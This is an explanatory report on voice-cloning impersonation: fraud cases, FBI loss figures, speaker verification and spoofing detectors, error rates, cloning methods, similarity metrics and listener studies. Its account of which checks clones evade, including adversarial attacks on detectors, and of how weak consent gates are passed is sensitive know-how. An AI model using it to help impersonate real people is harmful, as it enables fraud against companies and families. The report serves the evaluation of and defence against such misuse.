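# Measuring and restricting the ability of generative models to impersonate real people

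## What impersonation capability means and how errors are counted

Generative models are computer programs that learn from large collections of recordings, pictures or text and produce new material of the same kind. Some can produce speech in a particular real person's voice, or video that shows that person's face. Impersonation capability is how well a model's speech, images or video pass as that person's. The person whose voice a model copies is called the target speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) lists accessibility tools, virtual assistants and creative work among the technology's ordinary uses. People also use it for fraud and political deception.

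### Recorded fraud

On November 5, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people over a scheme to defraud companies around the world (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the department's term; news reports of the case use "artificial intelligence". Prosecutors put the sum at $129 million. The arrests took place in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. Extradition requests were pending at the time of the announcement, and the charges remain allegations.

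*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes how the alleged fraud worked. An employee in a company's accounting department received an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a follow-up phone or video call, the defendants used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes the executive's image. They then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated to order large wire transfers. According to the indictment, the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. Its victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank and a Florida pet food company.

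The Associated Press writes that the group used AI to impersonate both executives and attorneys, but its account of the calls describes a mimicked voice only for the chief executive. For the lawyer's part, prosecutors describe a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". A copied voice matters less for the lawyer, because an ordinary actor could play the part to an employee who has never heard the lawyer speak. The imitation of the chief executive had to convince someone who might know the real voice.

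Official figures on such fraud are new and coarse. The FBI first reported losses to AI-related scams separately in its report on 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. Most of the $893 million had little to do with copying the voice of someone the victim knew. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, and their use of AI ranges from mass-produced chat messages to fake celebrity endorsements. "Distress" scams, in which a caller mimics a loved one in trouble, accounted for a little over $5 million. The category closest to the New York case is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a company's executives or partners to obtain a payment. Businesses reported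 $30 million in AI-related losses of this kind in 135 complaints, but that figure combines losses from machine-written emails and cloned voices.

The true amounts are probably higher, but by how much is unknown. The FBI's AI total includes a loss only if the victim reports it and suspects that AI was involved. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and infers that many victims do not realise what part AI played. That inference is weak, because many of those scams may not have used AI. Individual cases give a better indication. The $129 million in the New York indictment is more than four times the FBI's whole 2025 figure for AI-related business email compromise, although the indictment covers a longer period and victims in several countries. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina*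 (2026) describes how an Italian private bank lost €95 million in February 2026 after a false WhatsApp message in the name of its parent company's chief executive and a cloned voice. The bank recovered part of the money.

Surveys reach people who never file a complaint. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Of the scams respondents reported, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. Here too, victims had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and the 12% includes every use of AI, not just voice cloning.

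### What a copied voice has to get past

Generative models can produce speech in someone else's voice in several ways. Text-to-speech turns text into speech, in whatever voice the model supplies. Zero-shot cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice from a short sample, called the reference recording, without further training of the model. Voice conversion makes one person's recorded or live speech sound like another person's.

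Whatever technique an impersonator uses, the result is checked by a human listener, a speaker-verification system, a spoofing detector, or some combination of these.

A human listener compares the voice with a memory of it, often in circumstances the caller has arranged. Arshad tells of a mother in Martinez, California, who answered a call from a man claiming that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a few panicked words in what sounded like the daughter's voice, cut the clip off, and shouted orders. The mother followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work. The evidence that the voice was a clone is that the mother recognized it, and the police were still investigating in October. If it was a clone, it did not have to be very good, because the clip was short, the speaker was supposedly distraught, and the listener had no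 calm moment in which to doubt. Sun and colleagues also mention robocalls that mimicked President Joe Biden's voice during the 2024 US primaries. Those calls had an easier audience in another respect, since nearly all the voters who picked up would have known the voice only from broadcasts.

A speaker-verification system automatically checks whether a recording comes from the claimed speaker. For example, a customer of a telephone service first records some speech, called the enrolment. When a caller later gives that customer's name, the system computes a score for how well the caller's voice matches the enrolment. This works against a stranger who speaks in an ordinary voice, but it is weak against a good clone, because the clone's voice does match.

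A spoofing detector is a classifier that scores whether speech is genuine, meaning recorded from a human, or spoofed, meaning synthetic or converted speech that passes as a real person's. The technical literature calls genuine speech "bona fide" and the detector a "countermeasure". A stand-alone detector has no enrolled voice to compare the recording with, so its score doesn't indicate whose voice it is. Speech from a human mimic, or from an actor reading a lawyer's script, counts as genuine, and a perfect detector would accept both.

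When each system works as its designers intend, the outcomes are these:

| Speech on the line | Speaker verification alone | Spoofing detector alone | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target speaker | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Another person, in their own voice | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A good clone of the target speaker | Likely to accept | Reject | Reject |

In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) call the combination spoofing-robust speaker verification. They ran the fifth in a series of public challenges for these systems and for stand-alone detectors. They kept the stand-alone task because a detector would be useful in many settings that have no verification system or enrolment, such as telephone fraud, forensics and disinformation on social media.

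An impersonation that passes one of the three checks may still fail another. Wang and colleagues write that listeners can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from genuine speech, yet many of the detectors in their challenge separated the two well. Conversely, in a 2024 comparison by Warren and others, which Sun and colleagues summarise, detectors missed some low-quality or robotic clips that human listeners correctly flagged.

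An attacker can also target a particular check. Of the 16 kinds of attack in the challenge's evaluation data, seven were adversarial, meaning they were designed to manipulate the detector, the verification system or both. An attack can raise a verification score without making the voice more convincing to a relative, and a detector may pick up traces in a voice that would convince a relative. A claim that a model "can impersonate people" is therefore incomplete unless it names the check and the conditions, such as a phone line or a clean recording.

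### False rejections, false acceptances and the threshold

A spoofing detector gives each clip a score, and a higher score means that the clip is more likely to be genuine. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold. The system accepts clips that score above it as genuine and rejects the rest as spoofed.

The system can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection is genuine speech that the system labels as spoofed, which locks the real customer out of the account. A false acceptance is spoofed speech that the system labels as genuine, which lets the impostor in. The false rejection rate is the share of all genuine clips that the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of all spoofed clips that it accepts. Wang and colleagues call a false rejection a "miss" and a false acceptance a "false alarm" because they treat genuine speech as the thing to detect.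 The two terms would be swapped if the thing to detect were spoofed speech.

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 clips known to be genuine and 1,000 known to be spoofed. At a certain threshold, the detector rejects 50 of the genuine clips and accepts 50 of the spoofed ones, so both error rates are 5%. The error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal is called the equal error rate (EER), which is 5% for this detector.

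The tester can now move the threshold without changing the detector. The figures in the top and bottom rows below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Genuine clips rejected | Spoofed clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (lenient) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| Where the errors are equal | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Higher (strict) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |

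Raising the threshold rejects more spoofed speech but also more genuine speakers, and lowering it does the opposite. This happens because the scores of the two groups overlap. Some genuine clips, perhaps noisy ones, score lower than the best spoofed clips, so no threshold can separate the two groups completely. Reducing both errors together requires a detector whose scores overlap less.

The EER is popular because it summarizes this trade-off in one number without requiring the tester to pick a threshold. It suits a first comparison of two detectors on the same clips. Wang and colleagues used it as the main measure for stand-alone detectors in earlier editions of their challenge series, but they give two reasons why it is a poor guide to actual use. First, an operator has to set the threshold in advance, whereas a tester can find the point of equal error only afterwards, on clips whose true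 labels are known. Second, the two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful. For their 2026 results they moved to a weighted measure that counted a percentage point of false rejections nearly twice as much as a percentage point of false acceptances, though another user could reasonably give more weight to false acceptances.

The frequency of spoofed speech also matters, and the EER does not reflect it. Suppose a telephone service uses the detector from the table and receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are spoofed. At the equal-error threshold, it stops 95 of the spoofed calls but also rejects 5% of the 99,900 genuine ones, or 4,995 calls, so only about one rejected call in 54 is an attack. At the lenient threshold, it stops 82 attacks and rejects 999 genuine calls, so about one rejected call in 13 is an attack. The service may accept the equal-error threshold, or even the strict one, if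 a rejection means an extra security question, but probably not if it means a frozen account. Two detectors with the same EER of 5% can also have quite different error rates at the threshold the service would use.

The same terms apply to speaker verification, but a verification system can falsely accept either a stranger's natural voice or a spoofed copy of the customer's. Wang and colleagues count these two errors separately. A system's low error rate against strangers' natural voices is therefore poor evidence of how well it will reject cloned ones.

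### Capability and product access

A model may be able to do things that a product built on it doesn't let users do. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published an assessment of six voice-cloning products, which Arshad summarises. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let the researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. Those companies had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed, and only required users to tick a box attesting that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder. All six companies sold voice cloning, but they differed in their gates, the conditions that someone must meet before a model, a feature or an output becomes available. A tick box is one of the weakest gates because a dishonest user can pass it with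 one click.

A developer can measure capability and access separately. To measure capability, its staff remove the product's restrictions, have the model imitate people who have agreed to take part, and test the imitations on listeners, verification systems and detectors. To measure access, they use an ordinary account, as an outsider would, and check whether the product will imitate the voice of someone who has not agreed. The two results can differ widely. A very capable model is of little use to a fraudster if the product offers only a few fixed voices. A mediocre model that accepts any uploaded recording may be good enough to fake a short, panicked phone call.

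Capability and access also change at different times. Putting a new model behind the same tick box raises capability, while adding an upload button can widen access without any change to the model. A measurement of one therefore does not stay valid for the other. Restricting only access works only if users have no other way to reach the model. If a model has open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and run, users can run it on their own computers without the restrictions in the developer's product.

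## How a model copies a voice and how much recorded speech it needs

A zero-shot cloning model can imitate people who are not in its training data. Developers make this possible by training the model on pairs of recordings by the same person. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used about 8.6 million such pairs in one set of experiments. For each pair, the model receives one recording and the text of the other, and has to reproduce the other. Because the two recordings contain different words, the model has to rely on what they share, which is mostly the voice, instead of copying the first. After training on enough speakers, it can extract the same features from a recording of someone new.

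### Two ways to carry a voice into new speech

One way to copy a voice is to summarize a recording of it. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a commercial model from the company MiniMax that does this. A speaker encoder turns a recording of any length into a speaker embedding, a fixed-size list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice. The encoder doesn't need a transcript of the recording. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes the embedding and the text to be spoken and predicts the new speech as a series of codes, 25 for each second of sound. Each code depends on the ones before it. Another network then turns the codes into a sound wave.

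A model can also copy a voice by continuing a recording of it. VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2023, does this in the way a language model continues a text. It receives the recording as a series of codes, along with the recording's transcript and the new text to be spoken. It then predicts which sounds come next. Because the most likely continuation of a person's speech is more speech in the same voice, the new text comes out in that voice. VALL-E's developers used three-second recordings.

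This kind of prompt gives the generator all the detail in the recording, including odd pauses and background noise, along with any mismatch between the sound and the transcript. A summary loses some of the voice but also leaves out some of these flaws. MiniMax uses "zero-shot" only for cloning with the encoder alone and calls cloning with a transcribed prompt "one-shot", while most other developers call both zero-shot.

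### Measuring how alike two voices are

To compare the two routes, researchers mostly use speaker similarity. They run a clone and a real recording through an encoder, usually one built for speaker verification, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The highest possible score is 1, for two embeddings that point in the same direction.

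Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. A real recording gives (2, 1, 2), a clone gives (1, 2, 2), and a stranger's voice gives (2, −2, 1). Each list has a length of 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9, so the bottom of the fraction is always 3 × 3 = 9. For the clone, the top is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which gives a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. For the stranger, the top is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, which gives 4/9, or 0.44. Real embeddings are much longer, and Ma and colleagues use one with 192 numbers.

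MiniMax tested its model on about 2,000 Chinese and 1,000 English samples. Each sample contains a reference recording and a second real recording of the same person for comparison. The word error rate is the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the audio.

| Speech compared with the reference | Similarity, Chinese | Similarity, English | Word errors, Chinese | Word errors, English |
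|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, encoder alone | 0.783 | 0.692 | 0.83% | 1.65% |
| Clone, encoder and prompt | 0.799 | 0.738 | 0.99% | 1.90% |
| Second real recording | 0.750 | 0.730 | 1.25% | 2.14% |

Adding the prompt brought the voice closer to the reference, mainly in English, but slightly increased word errors. MiniMax also trained separate models on part of its Chinese data to isolate the two routes. The encoder alone reached a similarity of 0.730, the prompt alone 0.726, and the two together 0.746, so neither route was clearly better for similarity, but combining them helped. In a matched comparison, Ma and colleagues found a clearer trade-off, with continuation giving higher similarity and their compact encoder giving fewer word errors on all three test sets.

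Continuation can also fail in a working product. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech service that first cloned voices by continuation. Users reported skipped words, silent gaps and loops. With reference recordings of 20 seconds or more, the model left out about half of every text. The developers switched to a mode that uses the recording only to set the voice, and added automatic checks on each piece of output. Skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7%, while voice similarity on clean recordings stayed the same.

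### What the similarity score leaves out

In MiniMax's results, the clones made with both encoder and prompt scored higher than a real second recording of the same person, in both languages. Since a clone can't be more like a person than that person is, the score probably also rewards likeness to one particular recording. A second real recording differs from the first because people sound different from day to day and microphones and rooms vary, whereas a clone may reproduce the reference's mood and acoustics along with the voice. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, say that their own high-scoring model imitates a reference's "acoustic quirks". The score of a second real recording is a useful benchmark, but a clone that exceeds it is not necessarily indistinguishable from the speaker.

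Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, showed that speaker similarity scores are easily affected by things other than the voice. They split each speaker's recordings into two groups and tested whether seven encoders could tell the groups apart. Since both groups came from the same person, the equal error rate should have been 50%, the same as chance, and it was when the groups were random. When they separated shorter clips from longer ones, the rate fell to between 30% and 39%, so the encoders were partly detecting length. Adding white noise to one group, at a hundredth of the power of the speech, lowered the rate to between 15% and 38%. A simple tone filter, which doesn't change who a listener hears, lowered it to 1% for one encoder.

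The same researchers tested which features of speech they could predict from the embeddings. They could predict average pitch and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch) well, but not speaking rate, the length of sounds, or variation in pitch and loudness. A clone with the right timbre and the wrong rhythm can therefore score well. In an extreme case from *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), a system scored 0.861 although its output was more than three times the proper length and its words were unusable. The extra length may have raised the score, because an encoder estimates a voice better from a longer clip.

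Scores also depend on the encoder. Mikheev and colleagues measured the same set of clones with three encoders and got averages of 0.766, 0.944 and 0.866. The ranking of systems can change too. IndexTTS2 scored higher than XTTS-v2 with the first encoder (0.695 to 0.575) but lower with the second (0.885 to 0.923). Model scores also differ from human judgement. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) report that the best of eleven speech models accounted for only 61% of the explainable variation in whether listeners heard two voices as the same person.

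### What fine-tuning adds

A developer with more speech from the target speaker can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on that person's recordings. Fine-tuning changes some of the model's parameters, so it is not zero-shot cloning. The change can be small, as in MiniMax, which keeps the whole model fixed and adjusts only the embedding that represents the speaker. Saygili and colleagues train a small add-on to the model for each voice, using one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of training on one data-centre graphics processor. For four speakers, the add-ons raised average similarity from 0.65 to 0.77.

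Fine-tuning a model on one person's speech can make the clone's delivery more like that person's while barely changing the similarity score. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the Qwen3-TTS model for each of 37 speakers, on an average of about 1.7 hours of speech. Similarity rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 in Chinese and from 0.77 to 0.78 in English, but the clones got closer to the real speakers in speaking rate, pauses, emphasis and intonation. On a five-point scale, listeners' ratings of how closely the delivery matched rose from 2.94 to 3.47 in Chinese and from 3.13 to 3.27 in English. Word and character errors also rose, and the Chinese rate more than doubled, from 0.73% to 1.78%.

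More training speech does not always produce a better clone. Saygili and colleagues trained two add-ons for one speaker, and the one trained on 580 seconds of speech scored lower than the one trained on 78 seconds (0.68 against 0.72). They suspect that whether the training and test speech come from the same recording session matters more than the amount. If so, part of what fine-tuning improves is likeness to a recording. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) used far more speech, from 3.5 to 18.5 hours per speaker. Similarity rose for all six speakers, but the gains ranged from 0.005 to 0.108. For two speakers with noisy reference audio, the fine-tuned model's clones were noisier than the original model's.

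### How live voice conversion differs

With text-to-speech, someone has to write each reply before the cloned voice can speak it. With voice conversion, the impersonator's own speech supplies the words, the timing and much of the expression. This suits a live call because the impersonator can answer questions and react to interruptions by talking.

Delay is one difficulty in live voice conversion that doesn't arise in ordinary text-to-speech. A live converter has to start producing speech before the speaker finishes the sentence. Many systems wait for a little of the upcoming speech before converting each sound, and delays of 40 to 60 milliseconds are typical for one common design. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that doesn't look ahead at all. It needs about 63 milliseconds of computing for each second of speech on a server processor, without a graphics chip. *X-VC* (2026) instead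 converts speech in short chunks with some surrounding context. In its tests, listeners rated the result closer to the target voice than the output of the other live systems.

The second difficulty is that traces of the original speaker can survive. A low word error rate is no evidence against this, because a converter that returned its input unchanged would lose no words. Testers also need to measure how much the voice has changed. Zero-VC's output had a similarity of 0.521 to the target speaker and 0.171 to the original speaker. Listeners rated its likeness to the target 3.88 on average. The impersonator's own habits of speech are another weakness, since a convincing timbre doesn't supply the target's turns of phrase or way of pausing.

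### The effect of recording length

Several groups have varied the length of the reference recording, and their results look contradictory.

Mikheev and colleagues added voice cloning to a model that generates video with sound. They found that voice similarity rose with the length of the recording up to about 4 seconds and hardly at all after that. Below 2 seconds, it dropped sharply on one of their encoders. They suspect that the system's separate speaker encoder, rather than its generator, can't handle very short clips. The plateau may have occurred because they trained the model only with references of at most 4 seconds.

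In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) had paid listeners, rather than an encoder, rate the similarity of cloned voices. The average ratings were 3.87 for references of 2 seconds, 3.94 for 4 seconds, 4.02 for 6 seconds and 4.03 for 8 seconds. The margins of error are about ±0.1, so the ranges for 2 and 8 seconds overlap slightly. The ratings are consistent with a small improvement that ends at around 6 seconds, but the model was already close to its best rating with 2 seconds.

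Ma and colleagues found no plateau in similarity when they cut excerpts of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from the start of one recording for each of 30 speakers. Average similarity rose from 0.378 at 3 seconds to 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569. The first two doublings each added 0.070 and the third added 0.051, so each additional second helped less than the one before. Similarity was higher at 24 seconds than at 3 for all 30 speakers. However, the model also uses a conventional speaker embedding, which the researchers always took from the full 24 seconds. Even the "3-second" clones therefore drew on some information from the longer recording, and someone who had only 3 seconds might get a worse clone.

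Saygili and colleagues report that Alania-2 reached a similarity of 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With longer recordings, the model increasingly got the words wrong. The speech recognizer's transcript had a character error rate of 47% at 60 seconds and 90% at 120 seconds. Long recordings don't cause this failure in every model. Chen and colleagues built a system for long references and tested it with 30 seconds to 30 minutes of speech. Similarity stayed about the same throughout, partly because a separate encoder supplies the timbre and the long recording serves mainly to convey the delivery. Speaking rate, emphasis and intonation improved up to about 10 minutes.

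The four studies of shorter recordings differ in almost everything that could affect the shape of the curve:

| Study | Speakers | Recordings | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikheev and colleagues | Up to 30 | English, studio | Three encoders |
| Kumar and colleagues | 20 | English, studio | 5 to 10 listeners per clip |
| Ma and colleagues | 30 | English, echo-free room | One encoder, against a different real recording |
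| Saygili and colleagues | 4 | From a Turkish speech corpus and a multilingual one | Another encoder, against a different real recording |

The models also differ. Kumar and colleagues average the whole reference into one summary of voice and style, which may stop changing much after a few seconds. Ma and colleagues' model condenses a recording into eight lists of numbers, which can hold more detail from a longer recording. Comparing the clone with a real recording other than the reference is also a harder test, because matching the reference's room or mood does not raise the clone's score. A longer reference may help on this test by showing more of how the person's voice varies.

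For these reasons, scores can be compared only within a study. They don't show that Alania-2 at 5 seconds (0.56) copies voices better than RSE-TTS at 3 seconds (0.378), or that either is worse than a model that scores 0.9 in another paper. Even within a study, small differences may not be meaningful, and Saygili and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05 on their own scale. A fair comparison would run the same recordings through all the models and score the results with the same encoders and listeners.

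### When the quality of the recording matters more

Purwar and Choudhary conclude that the quality and naturalness of a reference recording matter more than its length alone, but their evidence is weak. When they tested references of different lengths on a handful of speakers, some clones improved with longer recordings and others got worse. They made some of the long references by joining short clips, which introduced unnatural breaks, and they scored the clones with a program that predicts audio quality, not speaker similarity. The experiment shows that a long reference can work badly, but it doesn't measure how much quality matters compared with length.

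The Alania-2 tests give firmer support. When the background noise in a reference recording had about a sixteenth of the power of the speech, the model skipped 29% to 49% of the words, and it is not clear that adding more equally noisy speech would fix this. Using the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording instead of the first 20 raised similarity from 0.637 to 0.672 and reduced character errors from 3.2% to 2.4%, though the developers consider a similarity gain that small unreliable.

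Cleaning up a poor recording only partly solves the problem. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts*, Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2026) used a program to remove noise from reference speech recorded outside studios. For the model F5-TTS, predicted audio quality rose from 3.51 to 3.89, but similarity fell from 0.35 to 0.28. The scores don't show why similarity fell. The program may have removed some of the voice along with the noise, or the clone may have lost points only because it no longer shared the noise of the real recording, as the experiments by Carbonneau and colleagues would lead one to expect.

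Giraldo and colleagues also compared results using each speaker's longest and shortest available recordings as references. The longest averaged 7.7 seconds and the shortest 5.5 seconds. Similarity for F5-TTS was 0.35 with the longest recordings and 0.24 with the shortest, a large difference for about two extra seconds of speech. However, the long and short references were different recordings, not cuts of the same one, so differences in content or quality may explain part of the gap.

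### What "a few seconds is enough" means

A current model needs only a few seconds of clean speech to produce a short utterance with roughly the right pitch and timbre, in the same language and a similar tone as the recording. That is enough for some serious cases of fraud, and would be enough to produce the few panicked words that the mother in Martinez heard. The same recording may not be enough for a long conversation with a colleague, and the result may not pass a speaker-verification system.

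A short sample reveals little about how a person usually talks, because it captures only one speaking rate, one set of pauses and one mood. The clone tends to copy these. Ma and colleagues gave their model recordings of the same people reading the same passage in different ways. Clones made from fast readings took 7% less time to speak a sentence than clones made from normal readings, and clones made from slow readings took 13% more. High-pitched readings raised the clone's pitch by half an octave. A calm recording therefore gives little indication of how the speaker would sound in distress. Developers can add emotion in other ways. MiniMax, for example, trains a separate add-on for each emotion, using examples from other recordings. The resulting anger or fear is plausible but may not match how the target speaker expresses it. In voice conversion, the impersonator can act the emotion instead.

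A copied voice is harder to keep consistent over long passages. Alania-2 divides a text into pieces of at most 140 characters and uses the original reference recording for each one. When the developers instead based each piece on the end of the previous one, the words became more accurate but the voice drifted, and similarity fell by about 0.06 to 0.07. Returning to the reference prevents the drift, but every piece then starts from the same few seconds of delivery. Over several minutes, this sameness could help someone who knows the speaker recognize that the speech is synthetic, though none of these studies tested that.

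Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a verification encoder can tell speakers apart without representing their accents, so a high published similarity score is poor evidence that cloning has preserved an accent. Testing for that requires listeners who know the accent or a measure designed for it.

How closely a clone resembles the speaker in another language varies from model to model. Mikheev and colleagues found that similarity fell by about 0.05 on average when the text and the recording were in different languages. With MiniMax's encoder, clones of Chinese speakers scored 0.78 in Chinese and between 0.55 (Finnish) and 0.73 (Thai) in seven other languages. Adding a prompt in Chinese raised similarity in all seven but also raised word errors, from 4.5% to 8.1% in Finnish. An early version of Alania-2 scored 0.41 when it cloned a voice from an English recording into Turkish, while a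 model almost five times its size, trained further on the same developers' Turkish data, scored 0.64.

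## Whether people can tell a cloned voice from the real speaker

Listeners may mistake a cloned voice for a recording of a human, and they may mistake it for the voice of a particular person. Tang and Groh point out that one mistake doesn't imply the other, since people may be unable to tell a clone from a real recording and still not think it sounds like the person it copies. Conversely, a relative may recognize the voice and blame its odd sound on a bad phone connection.

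Fraud depends on listeners mistaking who is speaking at least as much as on their mistaking synthetic speech for real speech. In the New York case, the supposed lawyer only had to sound human, but the supposed chief executive also had to sound like the actual one. A flawless synthetic voice that resembles nobody saves a fraudster some work but doesn't impersonate anyone. In most listening studies, however, participants judge only whether a clip is real, so the results don't show how many people would accept a clone as someone they know.

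### Real or synthetic

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study of whether people can recognize synthetic speech, used an online game. Players heard one clip at a time, which they could replay, and judged whether it was real or fake. They were told the right answer immediately afterward. In all, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about genuine speech and the output of 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. A 2021 version of the game had 472 players and 13 systems. Müller works at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and at Resemble AI, one of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports assessed.

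Players correctly identified 72.9% of the fake clips in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026. Their accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws of synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of all recorded speech.

The overall figure for fakes is nearly stable, but it differs widely between systems. Players spotted 61.3% of the clips from commercial services, 65.9% of those from models that predict speech the way a language model predicts text, as VALL-E does, 75.4% of those from an older type of system, and 85.9% of those from the ASVspoof 5 challenge. An automatic detector correctly classified 94.5% of all clips. The average for fakes also depends on the mix of clips, because the game presented deceptive systems more often than easy ones.

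Signal detection theory offers a way to test whether players only became more suspicious. It treats a listener much like a spoofing detector: each clip gives an impression of how artificial it sounds, and the listener answers "fake" above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of fake and genuine clips, measured in standard deviations. A more suspicious listener has a lower threshold but the same d′. The formula is:

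d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of fake clips that listeners call fake, and F is the share of genuine clips they call fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell fake clips from genuine ones.

- For 2021, H is 0.729 and F is 1 − 0.727 = 0.273. This gives d′ = 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21.
- For 2026, H is 0.712 and F is 1 − 0.641 = 0.359. This gives d′ = 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92.

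Sensitivity therefore fell by about a quarter. The results fit a combination of more suspicion and poorer discrimination. If players had only become more suspicious, d′ would have stayed at 1.21, and a threshold low enough to make them doubt 35.9% of genuine clips would have let them catch about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. If they had only lost sensitivity, they would have scored about 68% on both kinds of clip. The exact values depend on the assumption of two normal curves of equal width. The finding that sensitivity fell does not, because greater suspicion alone should have raised accuracy on fakes, which instead fell slightly.

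It is less clear that the listeners themselves changed, because the clips were different. The fakes came from newer systems. The genuine clips came from three collections, one of them made up of speech found online, whereas the 2021 game used clips from the 2019 edition of the ASVspoof challenge. Listeners in 2021 might also have thought a noisy or compressed genuine recording sounded artificial.

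The proportion of fakes may also have affected the results. Müller and Choong write that each round had an even chance of presenting a genuine clip, but the overall accuracy they report, 68.7%, implies that only about 35% of the judgments concerned genuine speech. If players heard mostly fakes, they would have learned from the feedback to answer "fake" more often. The players were also self-selected and mostly young, and some may have taken part in both years.

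In other recent experiments, listeners leaned towards answering "real". *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs. For *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) included clones of Spanish celebrities speaking in interviews. The d′ values below are calculated from the average rates that each group published.

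| Experiment | Listeners | Correct on genuine clips | Correct on fake clips | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 game | 472 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 64.1% | 71.2% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67.4% | 60.8% | 0.73 |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 30 | 70% | 63% | 0.86 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 28 | 77.5% | 71.1% | 1.31 |

The clips differ too much to rank the listeners from the table. But in the last three experiments, people were right about genuine speech more often than about fakes. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also reports a consistent bias towards calling clones human. None of these experiments repeated an earlier one, so we can't rule out that suspicion has grown, but the results are evidence against the idea that listeners now generally distrust recordings.

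### Same speaker or a different one

Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 304 listeners whether two clips with different words were spoken by the same person. They had cloned the voices of 220 American volunteers, using each person's answers to two prompts. They did not tell the listeners that some of the voices might be synthetic.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers by the median listener |
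|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same speaker | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two speakers with similar voices | 11.1% |

The last row shows that listeners weren't answering "same" to everything. The clones were still imperfect, since about 59% of listeners accepted every real pair from one speaker but only 27% accepted every pair that contained a clone.

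The group that judged authenticity recognized about 61% of the clones as AI-generated. The other group accepted roughly 80% as the right person, so some clones must have sounded both artificial and like the target speaker. A test of authenticity alone would count these as failed imitations, although they might work well in a call where the listener isn't thinking about AI.

Tang and Groh got lower acceptance rates in a larger experiment, with 1,290 listeners and 100 American public figures. Listeners answered "same" for 59% of comparisons between a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, 69% of comparisons between two real recordings of one speaker, and 26% of comparisons between different speakers of the same gender, age bracket and accent group.

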